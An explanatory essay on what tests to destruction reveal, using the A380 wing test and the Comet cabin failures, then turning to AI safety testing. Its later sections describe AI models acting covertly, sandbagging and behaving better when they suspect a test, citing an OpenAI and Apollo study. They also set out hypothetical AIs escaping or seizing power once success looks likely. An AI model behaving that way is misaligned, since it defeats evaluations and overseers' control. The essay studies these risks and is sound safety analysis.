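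In a test to destruction, engineers raise the load until something breaks. They learn how strong the specimen was and which part gave way, but the result applies to other copies only to the extent that they match the specimen. Guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), lets manufacturers that rely on tests alone for a metal part with no alternative load path account for variation in the metal by raising the test loads by 15%.

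Testing a scale model is cheaper than testing the full-size structure, but shrinking a structure changes some quantities more than others. By the arithmetic of Wentworth's truss, the stress from a structure's own weight is only a tenth as great in a one-tenth scale model, so a model bridge can stand even if the full-size one would collapse. Engineers can correct for this by adding weights to the model, but only because they know the scaling rule.

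Aircraft regulators expect manufacturers to combine tests with calculation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *CS 25.301 Loads* and related rules, requires the structure to hold its ultimate load for at least three seconds. Manufacturers generally need to measure flight loads only up to about 80% of the limit load, and they calculate the rest. If the measurements show that the calculated loads were too low, EASA tells manufacturers to find out why instead of applying a blanket correction.

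### The A380 wing

In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of an A380 upward in a hangar in Toulouse to show that they could carry 1.5 times the limit load. Flight International reported that earlier tests at the limit load had gone "very well", and in one of them Airbus had held the load for about 45 minutes. This time a wing broke at 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% short of the target. Its tip had risen 24.3 feet, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006).

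The result was close to what Airbus had predicted. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* cites an Airbus statement that the company's calculations gave the wing no margin at ultimate load. Designers had removed as much weight as they could, so an error of about 3% in the calculations was enough for the wing to fail the test.

Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder, insisted the next month that the company would not repeat the test, and it never did. Engineers studied the break and designed metal strips to reinforce the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing. Users in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results* quoted an Airbus director who put the added weight at 30 kilograms, including the bolts, on an aircraft that could weigh around 600 tonnes at takeoff. The aviation journalist Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus fitted the strips to wings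 already built and planned to machine the extra strength into later ones. EASA reviewed the analysis and approved the approach, and European and American regulators certified the aircraft that December.

The evidence that the strengthened wing can carry 150% is therefore a calculation that Airbus corrected after the test. This is weaker evidence than a second test would have been, but it is reasonable. Under the FAA's later guidance, the need for a retest depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis. Airbus knew which part had broken, and its model was already accurate to within a few percent.

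An AI developer whose model narrowly failed a safety test could not use the same argument. It could retrain the model, but it could not calculate how often the new version would fail, so it would have to test again.

### The Comet's test cabin

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised at up to 40,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how de Havilland tested the cabin.

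British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation and twice its working pressure without bursting. De Havilland designed its cabin for 2.5 times working pressure and tested it to twice. The company and the Air Registration Board, which oversaw airworthiness, believed that a cabin undamaged by double pressure would not later fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. De Havilland built a 26-foot front section of the cabin and loaded it about 30 times to between one and two times working pressure, then 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure.

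By 1953, engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressurized cabins. The Board proposed that manufacturers apply 15,000 cycles at more than working pressure, with the extra pressure allowing for differences between cabins of the same design. De Havilland applied about 16,000 more cycles to its old front section, but only at working pressure. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles in all. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

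On January 10, 1954, a Comet known as Yoke Peter broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurized flights. Two months earlier, after a door repair, it had passed a proof test at 1⅓ times working pressure.

The airline grounded its Comets while engineers changed everything they thought might have caused the accident. They considered fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples after 900 pressurized flights, killing 21 people.

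The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research center, then put a third Comet, Yoke Uncle, in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin. Water barely compresses, so a burst would do little damage, whereas air at that pressure would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Engineers also flexed the wings to imitate gusts. The cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 cycles, 1,230 of them real flights. One investigator thought the total was equivalent to about 2,500 flights in service, because the test left out engine vibration and other sources of fatigue.

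| Cabin | Highest pressure known to have been applied, relative to working pressure | Pressurizations before failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank | 1⅓ | 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter, near Elba | 1⅓ | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, near Naples | Not stated, but less than 2 | 900 |

Investigators also built light wooden scale models of the Comet that broke apart at the suspected place, launched them from a balloon and photographed the falling pieces. The time an object takes to fall shrinks with the square root of the height, so a model at one twenty-fifth scale, for example, has to start at one twenty-fifth of the height and one-fifth of the speed to keep the paths the right shape. The pieces fell as the damage to the wreckage had suggested. After a wider search, a fishing boat brought up part of Yoke Peter's cabin roof, with signs of fatigue beside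 an opening for a radio aerial.

### Why the test section lasted so long

De Havilland had estimated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches. Investigators estimated that the stress at the edge was 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. The metal's breaking strength was about 65,000.

At double pressure, the edge stress should have been 86,000, and the test section should have torn. It survived because the overloaded metal stretched permanently and the surrounding skin took up some of the load. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched patch. On every later cycle, the pressure first had to undo that squeeze before it could put the patch in tension.

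A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the metal stretches at a constant stress of 50,000. Loading it to double pressure and then releasing the pressure leaves a stress of 50,000 − 86,000 = −36,000 (compression). Working pressure then adds 43,000, for a final stress of 7,000.

| Highest earlier pressure, relative to working pressure | Stress at the window edge in later flights (pounds per square inch) |
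|---|---|
| 1 | 43,000 |
| 1⅓ | 35,700 |
| 2 | 7,000 |

The strength test had therefore altered the specimen that de Havilland later used to measure fatigue. The company's chief structural engineer knew that this could lengthen the specimen's life, but thought 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. The court considered this view reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. In fact, the specimen lasted almost six times as long as Yoke Uncle, but only 1.8 times the expected 10,000 flights.

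The court called the early overloads only a partial explanation, since nobody could prove how much they had contributed. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near its windows, which could have changed the stress around them. It was a single specimen, and at high stresses the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can vary by at least 9 to 1. If de Havilland's section happened to be among the longest-lived, others could have failed at 18,000 / 9 = 2,000 cycles even if the overloads had not strengthened it.

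The court recommended testing two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules began in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

EASA's current *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* also says that until the fatigue test is complete, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test specimen has completed cycles. That limit alone would not have saved the Comets. When Yoke Uncle had completed 3,000 cycles without failing, the limit would have allowed 1,500 flights, more than either lost aircraft had made. But a fatigue test on a fresh cabin before the Comet entered service would probably have revealed the problem, because Yoke Uncle failed at 3,060 cycles, far short of 10,000.

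### A stress test for covert behavior

AI developers can deploy exact copies of the model they tested, so unlike aircraft makers, they don't have to worry about variation between specimens. But an AI model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training AI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers used these actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which an AI hides that it is pursuing goals of its own.

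Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models on written principles against deception and secret actions, and taught them to reason about the principles before acting. They then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 settings chosen to be unlike the training. To see whether the training could overcome an existing bad goal, they also tried it on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal.

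Across the tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. At that rate, a million such situations would produce 4,000 covert actions, although most ordinary requests give a model much less incentive to act covertly than these tests did. The training also largely stopped the model with the hidden goal from pursuing it, but the researchers still found misbehavior when they tried harder to provoke misbehavior.

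The researchers also could not rule out that awareness of testing explained part of the fall in covert actions. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, and the study found evidence that this belief made them less likely to act covertly.

Awareness could hide a large problem. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so 4% of the time in the rest. Its measured rate would be

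0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4%.

If it never suspected a test in real use, its rate there would be 4%, ten times as high.

Counting only the runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test would give the right answer in this example, but a real model might suspect one without writing it down. The situations that don't arouse suspicion may also be unusual in other ways, such as offering less to gain from breaking the rules.

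A developer could instead try to make the model less suspicious, for example by weakening the network's internal representation of being tested. This may expose behavior that ordinary tests miss, but the developer would then be testing an altered model, much as de Havilland tested an altered cabin. More realistic tests don't require altering the model, but they are hardest to build for the most important case, an AI with a real chance to take power, because nobody can safely give an AI that chance.

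### Can small steps test the decisive one?

Developers may not need to reproduce that case if they can approach it gradually. They usually train many smaller systems of a similar design before training a larger one, so what they learn from each should mostly apply to the next. Each generation of AI could also help people check a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay posted online, concludes that people would probably still die in that case. Its title comes from a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic that compares possible difficulties of alignment with past engineering projects. Evan Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away easily detected bad behavior, they are "very much up to that challenge". The essay replies that even an easy problem can be fatal if people have to solve it without trial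 and error.

Inventors had been building steam pumps for about 70 years when Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot finished a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. He left out the brakes and reportedly ran it into a wall. Pumps stay in place, so testing them would not have shown that a vehicle needed brakes. The essay describes a hypothetical developer that aligns a system not quite able to kill everyone, then builds a more powerful one. The old methods fail on the new system because of problems that some tinkering would solve, but the system is clever enough to pass its tests and escape before anyone can fix them.

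A commenter objected that this shows only that a new problem is possible. Calling it likely, the commenter argued, requires believing that each step forward will probably bring a catastrophic fault even when the last few steps did not. Another commenter agreed that the risk is unacceptably high but saw no good argument that it exceeds 50%. The essay's own guess is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

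How much small steps help depends on how risk changes with step size. Suppose one large leap in capability has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. If ten smaller steps each have a tenth of that risk, or 2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the risk instead falls with the square of the step size, each step has a risk of 0.2% and the total is about 2%. The argument for gradual development requires something like the second case, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

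Steven Byrnes thinks the argument about speed misses the point. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he accepts that trial and error would work if developers could run unlimited harmless tests of exactly what they care about. But he doubts any safe test environment could resemble a world of millions of fast-thinking AGIs that may have learned for the equivalent of centuries, even if people get there gradually.

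He makes this point by comparison with testing a bomb at a tenth of its yield to see whether the full-size one would ignite the atmosphere. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had to address that possibility by calculation, because no smaller explosion could have ruled it out. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a trained network.

An AI's behavior could also change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose an AI wants power and would gain G by seizing it, but would lose L if it tried and failed, perhaps because people would retrain it. If p is its chance of success, trying is worthwhile for it only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed

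L / (G + L).

If failure is four times as bad for an AI as success is good, the threshold is 80%. Successive versions with a 10%, 40% and 70% chance of success would behave well, and a version with an 85% chance would not. Testing the first three would not show where the threshold is.

Real AI systems may misjudge when they can succeed. If a weaker AI made this mistake in one opportunity out of 500, 1,000 independent opportunities would give an 86% chance of at least one failed attempt, which would warn people. Testers can create such opportunities by faking a chance to escape or to copy a password. This is probably the best argument for gradual testing, but it depends on the AI being unable to recognize the fakes. The OpenAI and Apollo study suggests that models can often recognize a test, and more capable ones may get better at it.

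Engineers have learned a great deal from bridge and aircraft failures because other people survived to investigate them. After the Comet accidents, investigators could recover wreckage from the sea, test another Comet in a tank and change the rules for every later airliner. After the first accident, near Elba, engineers modified the aircraft against every cause they could think of and put them back into service, but they lost another one to what was probably the same fault. If an AI system took control on its first real opportunity, people might not get the chance to attempt even one repair.
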